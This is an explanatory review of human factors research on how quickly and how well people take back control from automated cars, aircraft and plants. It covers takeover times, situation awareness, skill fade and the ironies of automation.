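# How long people need to take back control from automation, and whether they can at machine speed

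## What taking back control involves

Re-entry is a person's return to active control of a process that automation has been running. A pilot re-enters when the autopilot disconnects, and a driver does when an automated car reaches a stretch of road its software cannot handle. Most of the timing data comes from cars, because researchers can put a hundred people through the same simulated emergency and record their movements.

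Several things have to happen between the car's warning and the driver grabbing the wheel, some of them at the same time, although taking over looks like a single act from the outside. The visible steps tend to be the quickest.

### From the warning to steady driving

*Interrupted by my car?* (Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues, 2019) presents a thought experiment in which a driver is answering e-mail on a tablet while the car drives itself along a motorway. An online map shows roadworks 3 km ahead, and the car issues a takeover request, a signal for the person to resume control. The driver has 30 seconds. The driver looks up and sees that two lanes merge before the roadworks, but more than a kilometre away, so they type the last two sentences of the e-mail, checking the road now and then, send it and put the tablet down. The driver only then presses the button for manual control, steadies the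 car in its lane and steers through the merge.

With a 10-second warning, the same driver drops the tablet, presses the button, struggles to stay between the lane markings and brakes hard. The driver never notices the merge and nearly crashes. Although this example is not based on measurements, it includes every step in taking back control: noticing the signal, turning attention to the road, getting physically ready, understanding the situation, deciding, acting and stabilising.

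Drivers may not even notice the alert. They overlook lights on a display, and a loud radio or earphones can mask a tone. Janssen and colleagues also cite brain studies suggesting that people are less responsive to unexpected sounds while they drive or ride in an automated car. An alarm strong enough to be noticed may startle the driver.

Drivers need longer than a glance to turn their attention back to the road, because people rarely drop a task at once. They prefer to stop at a natural break, such as the end of a sentence, and some stay with the old task even when another is more urgent (researchers call this cognitive lock-up). The driver also has to put their hands on the wheel and feet at the pedals, and work out what is around the car, what the car is doing and why the automation has reached its limit. The driver then chooses a response, steers or brakes, and keeps correcting until the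 driving is as steady as usual.

*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) depicts these steps as three parallel processes, physical, visual and cognitive, which all start at the warning. Which process finishes last depends on the driver. Someone who is eating may know what to do before finding a place to put the food, while someone whose hands are empty but who is thinking about e-mail will probably be able to turn the wheel before knowing which way to turn it. After the first input, the driver repeatedly checks how the car responds and adjusts the steering.

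### Why hands on the wheel prove little

The best evidence that drivers are physically ready to take over before they are mentally ready comes from a Daimler driving simulator. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, analysed 89 drivers who typed texts and searched the internet on the car's central display while the car followed an SUV at 120 km/h. The drivers first got used to the system through two easy takeovers, each with 12 seconds of warning. Then, after about 26 minutes of automated driving, the SUV swerved out of the lane 50 metres short of a broken-down vehicle. A convoy filled the lane to the left, so drivers could avoid a crash only by braking. A driver who did nothing would hit the broken-down vehicle within 4.9 to 6.6 seconds.

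Zeeb and colleagues had filmed where drivers looked during the minute before the request, and grouped them by how long they looked away. The longest single spell with eyes off the road averaged 44 seconds in the least watchful group and under 9 in the most watchful. The groups showed no detectable difference in how quickly they put their hands on the wheel, which took 1.14 seconds on average across the whole sample. But the most watchful drivers began braking after 1.63 seconds and the least watchful after 2.31, by which time the car had travelled roughly 20 metres further. Of the least watchful drivers, 45% crashed, compared with 15% of the most watchful.

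How the drivers crashed is more informative than how late they braked. Only two drivers in the study hit the broken-down vehicle. All the others who crashed hit traffic in the left lane, the only place without room. They were physically ready to respond and did so, but they had misunderstood the situation on the road.

These results have two limitations. The drivers chose how long to look away, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as caution. And the drivers worked the display with a knob, whereas holding a phone or tablet would presumably delay the hands as well. A second simulator study, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), avoids the first problem by assigning drivers a task (writing an e-mail, reading news or watching a video) or no task, in four situations that were not emergencies. Again the tasks did not change how fast the hands returned, and they hardly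 changed when drivers intervened. But drivers who had been reading or watching a video then strayed 8 to 9 cm further from the middle of the lane. That error is small on an empty road, but timing only the first reaction would not have detected it.

Drivers can fail to take back control even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested drivers on a track in cars with highly reliable automation that they had to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the path, and some drivers had been told explicitly what the system could not do. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to the drivers' expectations, arguing that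 they saw the object but did not grasp that they had to act.

### Situation awareness

Those drivers lacked what is usually called situation awareness. The most cited definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divides it into three levels. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) give a driving example of each in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. At level 1, perception, the driver notices a van, a road sign and rain. At level 2, comprehension, the driver understands that the van is close and in the blind spot, and that the rain has made the road slippery. At level 3, projection, the driver foresees that if the van keeps drifting, it will hit this car before the exit. (These levels are unrelated to the levels of driving automation, which use the same numbers.) In Endsley's terms, the drivers on the test track had perception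 but failed at projection, because they did not foresee that their own car would not stop.

Awareness cannot be observed directly, so Endsley developed a test for it called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict and blanks the screens. The participant then answers questions at each of the three levels, such as where the nearest car is, whether it is gaining, and whether it will reach the merge first. The researcher marks each answer right or wrong using the simulator's data. A simpler method is to have people rate their own awareness, using a questionnaire called SART, but people cannot report what they do not know they have missed. Some researchers use both. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* reports higher scores on both SAGAT and SART when a sound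 alone warned of enemy obstacles.

SAGAT tests memory, but a driver who can check a mirror in half a second doesn't need to remember what was in it. Freezing the simulation to ask questions interrupts the task, and people who expect questions may start watching for the things they think they'll be asked about. Researchers also can't use SAGAT on most real roads or in most real cockpits, because they can't stop the task there.

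A more basic objection to situation awareness is that the concept easily becomes circular. An investigator can conclude from a crash that the driver had lost situation awareness, then give that loss as the cause of the crash. The term works better as a description of what a person knew at a given moment, backed by evidence other than the outcome. It also has no set threshold, and Mutzenich and colleagues concede that it is hard to say how much awareness is enough to start driving, even for someone sitting in the car.

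### The clocks that run during a takeover

Four intervals describe the timing of a takeover.

| Term | The clock starts | The clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | at the takeover request, or at the critical event if there is no request | at the person's first deliberate control input |
| Time budget | at the takeover request | when the automation reaches its limit or harm occurs |
| Takeover buffer | at the first deliberate control input | when the automation reaches its limit or harm occurs |
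| Stabilisation time | at the first deliberate control input | when the person controls the process as steadily as in normal manual operation |

The buffer is the time budget minus the takeover time. If it is negative, the driver is too late. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) traces the idea to a 2017 proposal by Marberger and colleagues, who judged how available a driver was by subtracting the time a safe takeover requires from the time budget.

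A positive buffer does not guarantee that the driver will regain full control in time. Suppose the car asks the driver to take over 10 seconds before a lane closes. The driver makes a first deliberate steering movement after 3 seconds, which leaves a buffer of 7 seconds, but needs another 9 seconds to drive as steadily as usual. The driver therefore reaches the closure 2 seconds before regaining full control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* criticizes many studies for timing the first physical reaction and neglecting the slower recovery that follows.

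Published takeover times need careful reading because researchers stop the clock at different moments. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) gives the accepted definition as the time from the request to "the start of manual driving". It reports that some studies take this to mean the first sign of physical readiness (hands on the wheel, or a press of the button for manual mode), while others take it to mean the first conscious steering or braking. The paper itself uses conscious input, typically a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% down. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies, accepts a button press as well as braking and steering. The difference matters because a driver can grip the wheel or press a button without thinking.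 Mean takeover times in this literature range from under a second to almost 20 seconds, so it is worth checking what the driver had done when the clock stopped before relying on any figure.

### Driving automation levels and three kinds of re-entry

How much of this work falls to the driver depends on the car's level of automation. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car needs no driver on any road. Taking back control matters most at Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in with little or no notice. At Level 3, the driver may look away, as in the e-mail example, but must respond to a takeover request.

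Unlike a Level 2 system, a Level 3 system therefore has to recognise its own limits. The International Organization for Standardization's technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) calls a failure or limit "silent" if the system neither recognises nor communicates it. The report also sorts system limits by how much time they leave the driver, which suggests three kinds of re-entry.

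**Planned re-entry** happens at a point known in advance. For example, a driver whose motorway exit is 10 km away can finish an e-mail, stretch and look around before taking over. ISO largely leaves aside driver performance in this case.

**Re-entry at short notice** follows a takeover request that gives the driver limited time. ISO's example is a construction site that the car detects ahead and cannot handle. This is the central case for Level 3. The car may keep driving while the driver gets ready, perhaps with reduced capability. It may also begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, which brings the car to a safer state when nobody takes over.

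**Forced re-entry** happens when automation fails without advance warning. For example, a Level 2 car enters a construction zone and follows the wrong lane markings without sounding an alarm, and the driver has to override the steering. The driver must notice the error without the help of a takeover request, and people are worse at this when supervising automation than when driving by hand. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than people driving by hand, and came closer in time to a collision. Other failures trigger an alarm but leave no time to prepare, as when the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

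How hard it is to take back control depends on whether the automation can report what went wrong, as well as on how much warning it gives. Mutzenich and colleagues describe field trials in which remote operators had to help semi-autonomous vehicles in rough terrain. Operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, but 162 seconds on average when it requested help and could not give a cause.

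A driver at motorway speed does not have 162 seconds to take back control unless the car can first stop itself. On a road, at least, the lane markings stay in place while the driver looks for them. In other processes, the situation may change again before anyone has understood it, or a hundred systems may need the same operator at once. More warning time or a better alarm may not help in those cases. What must be true of a process for a person to usefully take back control of it?

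## Why people lose track of a process that automation runs

To take back control, a person needs to know how the process works and what state it is in. Automation tends to put people "out of the loop", meaning that they neither control the process nor follow it closely enough to know its current state. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gives the classic explanation. Its examples come mostly from industrial plants, with some from the flight deck, but its argument applies to any process that a machine normally runs and a person has to take over when something goes wrong.

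### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. They automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job becomes an arbitrary set of tasks, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over is harder than the routine work that the machine now does. When the operator has to step in, something is probably wrong with the process, and correcting it will take unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

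Operators get less practice at controlling a process once automation runs it. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may handle the controls like a beginner. That operator will also struggle to interpret the dials, because an odd movement could come from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and classroom lessons without practice do little to replace it.

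The operator also lacks current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. This let them make predictions and decisions that they could use later. An operator who suddenly has to act has none of these to draw on, and must decide from the little information on the displays at that moment.

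Automation therefore leaves people with a task that only someone already in control could do well. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

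Bainbridge reasoned from a handful of studies, and some steps of the argument could be right even if others are wrong. For example, a pilot might keep manual flying skills and still not know where the aircraft is. Later experiments support some steps much better than others.

### Attention and trust

People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Plants therefore use alarms to catch rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

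Pilots' attention also drifts. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) interrupted 16 airline pilots in a simulator about every two minutes to ask what kind of thoughts they were having. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand from the basic instruments.

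A fully alert person can still fail to check an automated system, which researchers call complacency or over-reliance. If a system has been right a thousand times, checking it again seems pointless and usually is. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a 1987 Northwest Airlines crash at Detroit that only one person on board survived. The crew tried to take off with the flaps and slats on the wings in the wrong position. The aircraft had an automatic warning for this mistake, but it failed, and the crew had relied on it instead of checking the settings themselves.

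Over-reliance gets worse as automation improves. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, calls this the automation conundrum: as a system becomes more reliable and capable, its operators know less about its state and are less likely to be able to take over. Making the system fail more often would not solve the problem because operators would stop trusting it, as Bainbridge pointed out.

Reliable automation can still be worthwhile despite these effects. If failures become a hundred times rarer and people handle each one twice as badly, the total harm falls sharply. But designers cannot assume that operators will stay equally good at taking over as failures become rarer.

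How far attention drifts also depends on the setting. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that studies disagree about whether drivers of partly automated cars look away from the road more when the automation is on. Looking at the road is also not enough to prevent a crash. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, drivers crashed into objects they were looking at.

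### Watching and doing

People remember less of what they watch than of what they do. Someone who has ridden to a friend's house many times as a passenger may still be unable to find the way alone. They may have looked out of the window for the whole trip, but they never had to choose a turn.

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) looked for this effect in takeovers. People worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to make or recommend decisions. The level of automation ranged from intermediate, where people shared the work with the program, to full. When the program failed, low situation awareness went together with slower decisions. People who had kept some control lost less awareness than people under full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people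 who only had to accept the program's decisions shifted from active to passive processing and no longer worked through the problem themselves.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar benefit from leaving people part of the job. When a computer found and identified targets but pilots made the final decision to release a weapon, the pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation.

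Mercer, Gabets and colleagues at NASA tested whether finding a problem yourself helps you solve it. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, eight retired air traffic controllers, with about 25 years' experience on average, managed a simulated sector of high-altitude airspace. They had to resolve conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. In one condition, the controllers watched the radar and found the conflicts themselves. In the other, the screen hid all the traffic until software detected a conflict, then showed every aircraft at once with the conflicting pair highlighted.

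Across all the runs, controllers gave an instruction to resolve the conflict within 30 seconds in 59% of cases when they had found it themselves, and in 49% when the software had. This gap almost disappeared in the runs that lasted an hour (53% against 51%), which weakens its apparent support for Bainbridge. In those runs, controllers were faster on average when the software found the conflict, at 45 seconds against 68, although with only eight controllers this difference could be chance. They answered about three quarters of the questions on situation awareness correctly in both conditions. They took 7.1 seconds to answer when the software did the detecting and 6.1 seconds when they did it themselves, a difference too small to matter much in practice.

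The comparison should, if anything, have favoured the controllers who detected conflicts themselves, because their timing started only when they reported a conflict on the keyboard, after they had already been studying the two aircraft. In the other condition, timing started while the controller was looking at an empty screen. It seems experienced people can often rebuild enough of a picture in under a minute if a display shows them the whole situation and points to the problem.

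Controllers who had not been following the traffic may have found cruder solutions, though. Mercer and colleagues suggest that they considered fewer factors and chose simpler instructions, such as a change of altitude. The simulator may partly explain this, because its screen went blank again as soon as the conflict was resolved, which made it awkward to turn an aircraft aside and later put it back on course.

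### Automation that hides what it is doing

Even an attentive person cannot follow a process if the automation hides what the process is doing. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. Kaber and Endsley describe a case from the 1980s in which a Boeing 747 over the Pacific was losing power in one engine, and the autopilot kept compensating for the uneven thrust. The crew did not realise how much correction the aircraft needed until the autopilot was no longer supplying it. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before they regained control.

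Automation can also confuse people when it works as designed. Endsley's *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* lists questions that pilots ask about their systems, including "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?" The presentation also describes the 1995 accident near Cali, Colombia. The crew of a Boeing 757 accepted a late runway change and typed R into the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along a programmed route. They meant Rozo, a radio beacon marked R on their map, but in the computer's database R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá.

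The aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. The computer's display showed their route clearly but not the terrain. They turned back towards their course, but the aircraft had been descending the whole time, and it hit a mountain.

The captain and first officer at Cali were both highly experienced, and both were busy with the computer. Telling them to monitor more closely would not have helped much, because the screen they were monitoring did not show what they needed to know.

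Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. If operators have to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer must also make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even when this is less efficient. This conflicts with the usual reason for automating, which is that a computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster. The operator then cannot check each decision in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for this if it was not good enough to make the decisions.

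### Does more automation make failures worse?

If being involved in a process helps people keep track of it, each further task that designers automate should make recovery harder. Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation on 30 students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the screen, came up with strategies, chose one and carried it out. In some runs, the automation switched off three times without warning, for a minute each time.

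While the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only to carry out what they had decided. They did worse when they and the computer both proposed strategies. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that people recovered less well from automation failures when the computer had been carrying out the tasks for them. Endsley reports that recovery was slowest when people had been able to queue up tasks for the computer in advance.

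A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, once from least to most automated and once from worst to best result. They counted two results as tied unless they differed significantly, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A rank correlation of +1 means results improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means they worsened with every step.

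| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally went with better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. The correlations measure how consistent the direction was, not how large the effect was, so a correlation of −0.34 could go with a delay of half a second or half a minute. Results for awareness also differed between experiments, falling with more automation in Endsley and Kiris's navigation task (−0.84) but rising in Endsley and Kaber's task with the boxes (+0.60).

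The analysts then looked at six experiments that compared automation that only gathers and interprets information with automation that also selects or carries out an action. The correlation with performance after failure was −0.90, and the analysts recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a takeover matters. The advice is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found, but the correlation comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four didn't measure performance after a failure.

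Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that any of this tells designers much about real workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. With more automation, routine performance improved in one of those four, got worse in another, and did not change in the other two. They add their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Automating more of the operators' procedures left their performance unchanged and improved their situation awareness.

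Their objection is serious, because professionals know their process far better than students know a computer task they learned that morning. But it leaves the main question open. Of the four experiments with non-students, only one measured how well people performed after the automation failed (it found no effect), and the nuclear experiment does not report that outcome either. For professionals, then, there is little evidence that more automation harms recovery. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off and argues that a mixture of simplification and elaboration can resolve some of the doubts about using it in design.

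### Which skills fade

Casner and colleagues' study of airline pilots best shows which skills professionals keep and lose. A 1971 experiment had already suggested that some skills fade more than others. Pilots who had stopped flying for four months could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising faults. Airline pilots do not stop flying, so Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether supervising automation maintains these skills.

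The 16 pilots flew the Boeing 747-400 professionally and averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. In a simulator of the same aircraft, they flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot gives up the landing and climbs away. Casner and colleagues switched off different parts of the automation. In the hardest condition for hand-flying, the pilots had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. Only two of the 16 ever practised flying this way.

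The pilots flew the arrival well, going off course in one of 48 assignments and straying more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in five. Their speed control was worst when some automation was still on. In the missed approach, pilots with the flight director and automatic throttle missed 38% of their speed targets, compared with 6% when they had neither. Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots may not fully understand the automatic throttle when they use it without the autopilot.

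The pilots had more trouble with navigation. Without the flight management computer, they had to find their way with radio beacons and paper charts, which they had all learned to do in training but no longer practised. All but one could tune the equipment correctly. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to break off the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error. The pilots remembered which buttons to press, but they failed to look at the chart at the right moments, work out where they were and think about what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping this mental picture up to date is "flat-out intellectual work".

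Pilots also had difficulty diagnosing faults. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and made the pilot's altimeter wrong. All 16 pilots remarked that something was odd, but only 11 compared the reading with the other altimeters in the cockpit. Seven of those 11, and all five who made no comparison, drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Later, every airspeed reading in the cockpit became false. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed down until they triggered the stall warning, which signals that the wings are close to losing lift. Half of the pilots triggered it no more than twice, and the rest between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's training did no better.

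Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and trigger more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their mental skills by following along while the computer flies. That is a reasonable guess, but with 16 pilots and a single test, it is hard to rule out that some people are simply both more distractible and worse at diagnosis. The study also cannot show how much skill each pilot had lost, because no one had tested them years earlier.

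The study by Casner and colleagues shows that hand-flying skills hold up far better than Bainbridge's argument would suggest, at least among people who once learned them thoroughly. All 16 pilots had done considerable hand-flying on basic instruments early in their training. Casner and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to pilots who train with less of it.

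## How quickly drivers make their first control input

Drivers who have to take over a car vary widely in how soon they steer or brake. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues measured four times from the takeover request: when the driver's gaze first moves, when it reaches the road, when the hands reach the wheel and when the driver intervenes. The last is the takeover time, and many later studies adopted the steering and braking thresholds they used to define it. Drivers received the request 5 or 7 seconds before the critical event, and average takeover times ranged from 2.06 to 3.65 seconds across the conditions.

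Reviewers do not always distinguish between when the driver's hands reach the wheel and when the driver intervenes, so reviews can report different takeover times for the same experiment. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, lists Zeeb and colleagues' takeover time as 1.14 seconds, which is how long the hands took to reach the wheel. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, list the same experiment at 2.09 seconds, the time to the first braking or steering.

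Eriksson cites research in which people driving manually took about one second to respond to sudden braking ahead. Young and Stanton (2007) found average braking times of 2.13 seconds when the car controlled its own speed and 2.48 seconds when it also steered. Drivers in that study were supposed to be watching the road throughout.

### What 129 studies found

The most thorough analysis of takeover times, by Zhang and colleagues, covered 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies provided 520 average takeover times, each for a group of drivers in a particular condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

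The drivers at the two ends of this range had very different tasks. In a study near the lower end, participants only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, which took them 0.87 seconds. At the upper end, a display counted down from 60 seconds, and drivers took over after about 20 seconds.

To find out what makes drivers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues first compared the average times within studies that had tested two conditions. These comparisons give the best evidence of cause and effect, because little else differed between the conditions. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The model's baseline is an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above, following an audible request. The driver has been doing a visual task without holding anything, and has no other traffic to consider. The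 estimated time for this takeover is 2.15 seconds.

| Change in conditions | Average difference within studies | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget (in the model, low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Eyes closed before the takeover* | +1.19 s | not included |
| Other traffic to consider* | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
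| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s | not included |
| Any takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | not included |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |
| Audible request instead of a visual one only* | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |

\* The within-study figure comes from five or fewer studies.

The two estimates for a handheld device differ partly because the model treats the effect as a percentage increase. Holding a device lengthens the predicted takeover time by about 26% in all conditions, which adds 0.56 seconds to an urgent takeover and 0.9 seconds to one of low urgency. Much of the delay is physical. Zhang and colleagues cite their own experiment, in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and process the request.

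Tasks that occupied only the ears or the mind did not significantly change takeover times. A newer simulator experiment, *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with this, although it timed a later stage, from the driver's first input until the car was past the hazard. Its 38 drivers took over while talking, doing a memory task or doing nothing else. The time they took depended more on the hazard (a pedestrian in the road or a crashed car) than on what they had been doing.

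The figure for closed eyes comes from so few studies that new ones could easily change it. It is also weak evidence of how quickly a sleeping driver would respond, since a person resting with closed eyes can still be listening for the request to take over.

Age made no consistent difference in the six studies that compared age groups, even with ages as far apart as 20 and 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may also be more cautious and take over promptly when they could have waited. Later work has not settled whether age matters. Liang and colleagues' review of 100 articles up to 2025 describes one study in which older drivers were slower and another that found no significant difference.

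### Why drivers with less time respond faster

Drivers take longer to make their first input when they have a larger time budget, even though a longer warning does not slow their reflexes. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the controls, but skips those steps when there are only a few seconds.

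Takeover time depends partly on the deadline that researchers set. Across the 520 average takeover times, drivers took a mean of 3.95 seconds when urgency was low, 3.03 when it was medium and 2.25 when it was high. The overall average of 2.72 seconds therefore depends on the mix of experiments that researchers ran, and more than half of the averages came from highly urgent ones.

Drivers who make their first input quickly have often skipped a useful step. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers responded sooner with 5 seconds of warning than with 7. Zhang and colleagues cite it as one of several experiments in which short time budgets or high workload led to quick but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering. They also cite an earlier review of eleven studies, which concluded that drivers with longer time budgets take over more slowly but better.

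Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis reached the same conclusion in a more recent review of 51 studies. According to a summary by NRSO, a road-safety observatory in Athens, shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving and less steady lane-keeping. These correlations cannot show that haste caused the rough driving, because an urgent situation calls for hard braking anyway. The experiments that changed only the amount of warning are better evidence.

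Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent, but they can still be too slow. Eriksson describes a study by Payre and colleagues (2016) in which drivers took 8.7 seconds on average to take over when given a 30-second warning. When given a 2-second warning, they took 4.3 seconds on average, more than 2 seconds too long.

A quick first input can also be the wrong one, and it would still be recorded as a fast takeover. Favaro and colleagues put 40 people in a simulator that handed back control in an S-shaped curve, with no obstacle to avoid. After taking over, 78% accelerated and steered instead of braking, and about a third of those later remembered braking. The car left its lane in 69% of cases, but all except one participant described the takeover as successful.

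### Drivers who are not in a hurry

Most takeovers on real roads should be planned rather than made in an emergency, as when a driver leaves a motorway. Eriksson noticed that almost nobody had measured how long drivers take in planned takeovers, and ran an experiment that he later published with Neville Stanton.

Twenty-six people sat in a stationary Jaguar and drove along a simulated motorway at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds a voice asked them to take control or hand it back, and Eriksson told them to comply only when they felt it was safe. In one drive they had nothing else to do, and in another they read *National Geographic* while the car drove itself. They took over by pressing a button on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard.

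The median time to take control was 4.6 seconds without the magazine and 6.1 seconds with it. Individual times ranged from just under 2 seconds to 25.75 seconds, and the longest was in a drive without the magazine. Waiting 25 seconds because nothing is urgent is not a failure, but an engineer who had designed the handover around an average of 2.72 seconds would have misjudged how long nearly all of these drivers took.

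Eriksson then repeated the test on public motorways in England. Twelve drivers supervised a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, with a safety driver beside them. They received the same spoken request as the simulator drivers and had no magazine. Their median response time was 3.08 seconds, about a second and a half shorter than in the simulator, and the slowest response took 15.41 seconds.

The real road may have made people quicker, because a mistake there could hurt them. But the Tesla drivers could take over by braking, steering or pushing a stalk by the wheel, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. The Tesla drivers had also received extra training and had used driver assistance before. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the gap how much simulators inflate takeover times.

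Eriksson argues that simulators are still a good guide because the times from the road and the simulator correlated at 0.97. However, he had first sorted both sets from fastest to slowest, so they were bound to rise together. The correlation shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, with most drivers close together and a few much slower, but not that a person who is slow in the simulator will be slow on the road.

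Drivers who are free to look away behave differently from people supervising a Tesla. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, tested 30 Volvo employees, none of them test drivers, on a public road in Gothenburg. A second driver controlled the car from the back seat, using pedals and a steering wheel hidden from the participants. The participants believed the car was driving itself and were allowed to use their phones. When a tone sounded and a message appeared behind the steering wheel, they had 6 seconds to take over by holding down two buttons.

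When the request came, 37% of the participants' gaze was on the road. One second later it was 8%, because they had looked down to read the message. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to normal. Some of them may therefore have pressed the buttons before they had taken in the traffic. The pattern of their gaze did not change noticeably over four takeovers in the same hour.

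### Who were the 1,143 fast drivers?

The fastest real-world figures come from companies that build automated cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, with the manufacturers' own averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average is less than half of Zhang and colleagues' average, and about the time a person driving by hand takes to react when a car ahead brakes suddenly.

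Liang and colleagues do not identify these drivers, but they were probably professionals whose job was to watch the car. Eriksson cites a 2015 report in which Google's professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to failures of its prototypes, across 272 events on public roads. This is nearly the same as the lowest of the four manufacturers' averages. Favaro and colleagues note that California's rules required the human driver to monitor the surroundings at all times and be able to take control immediately.

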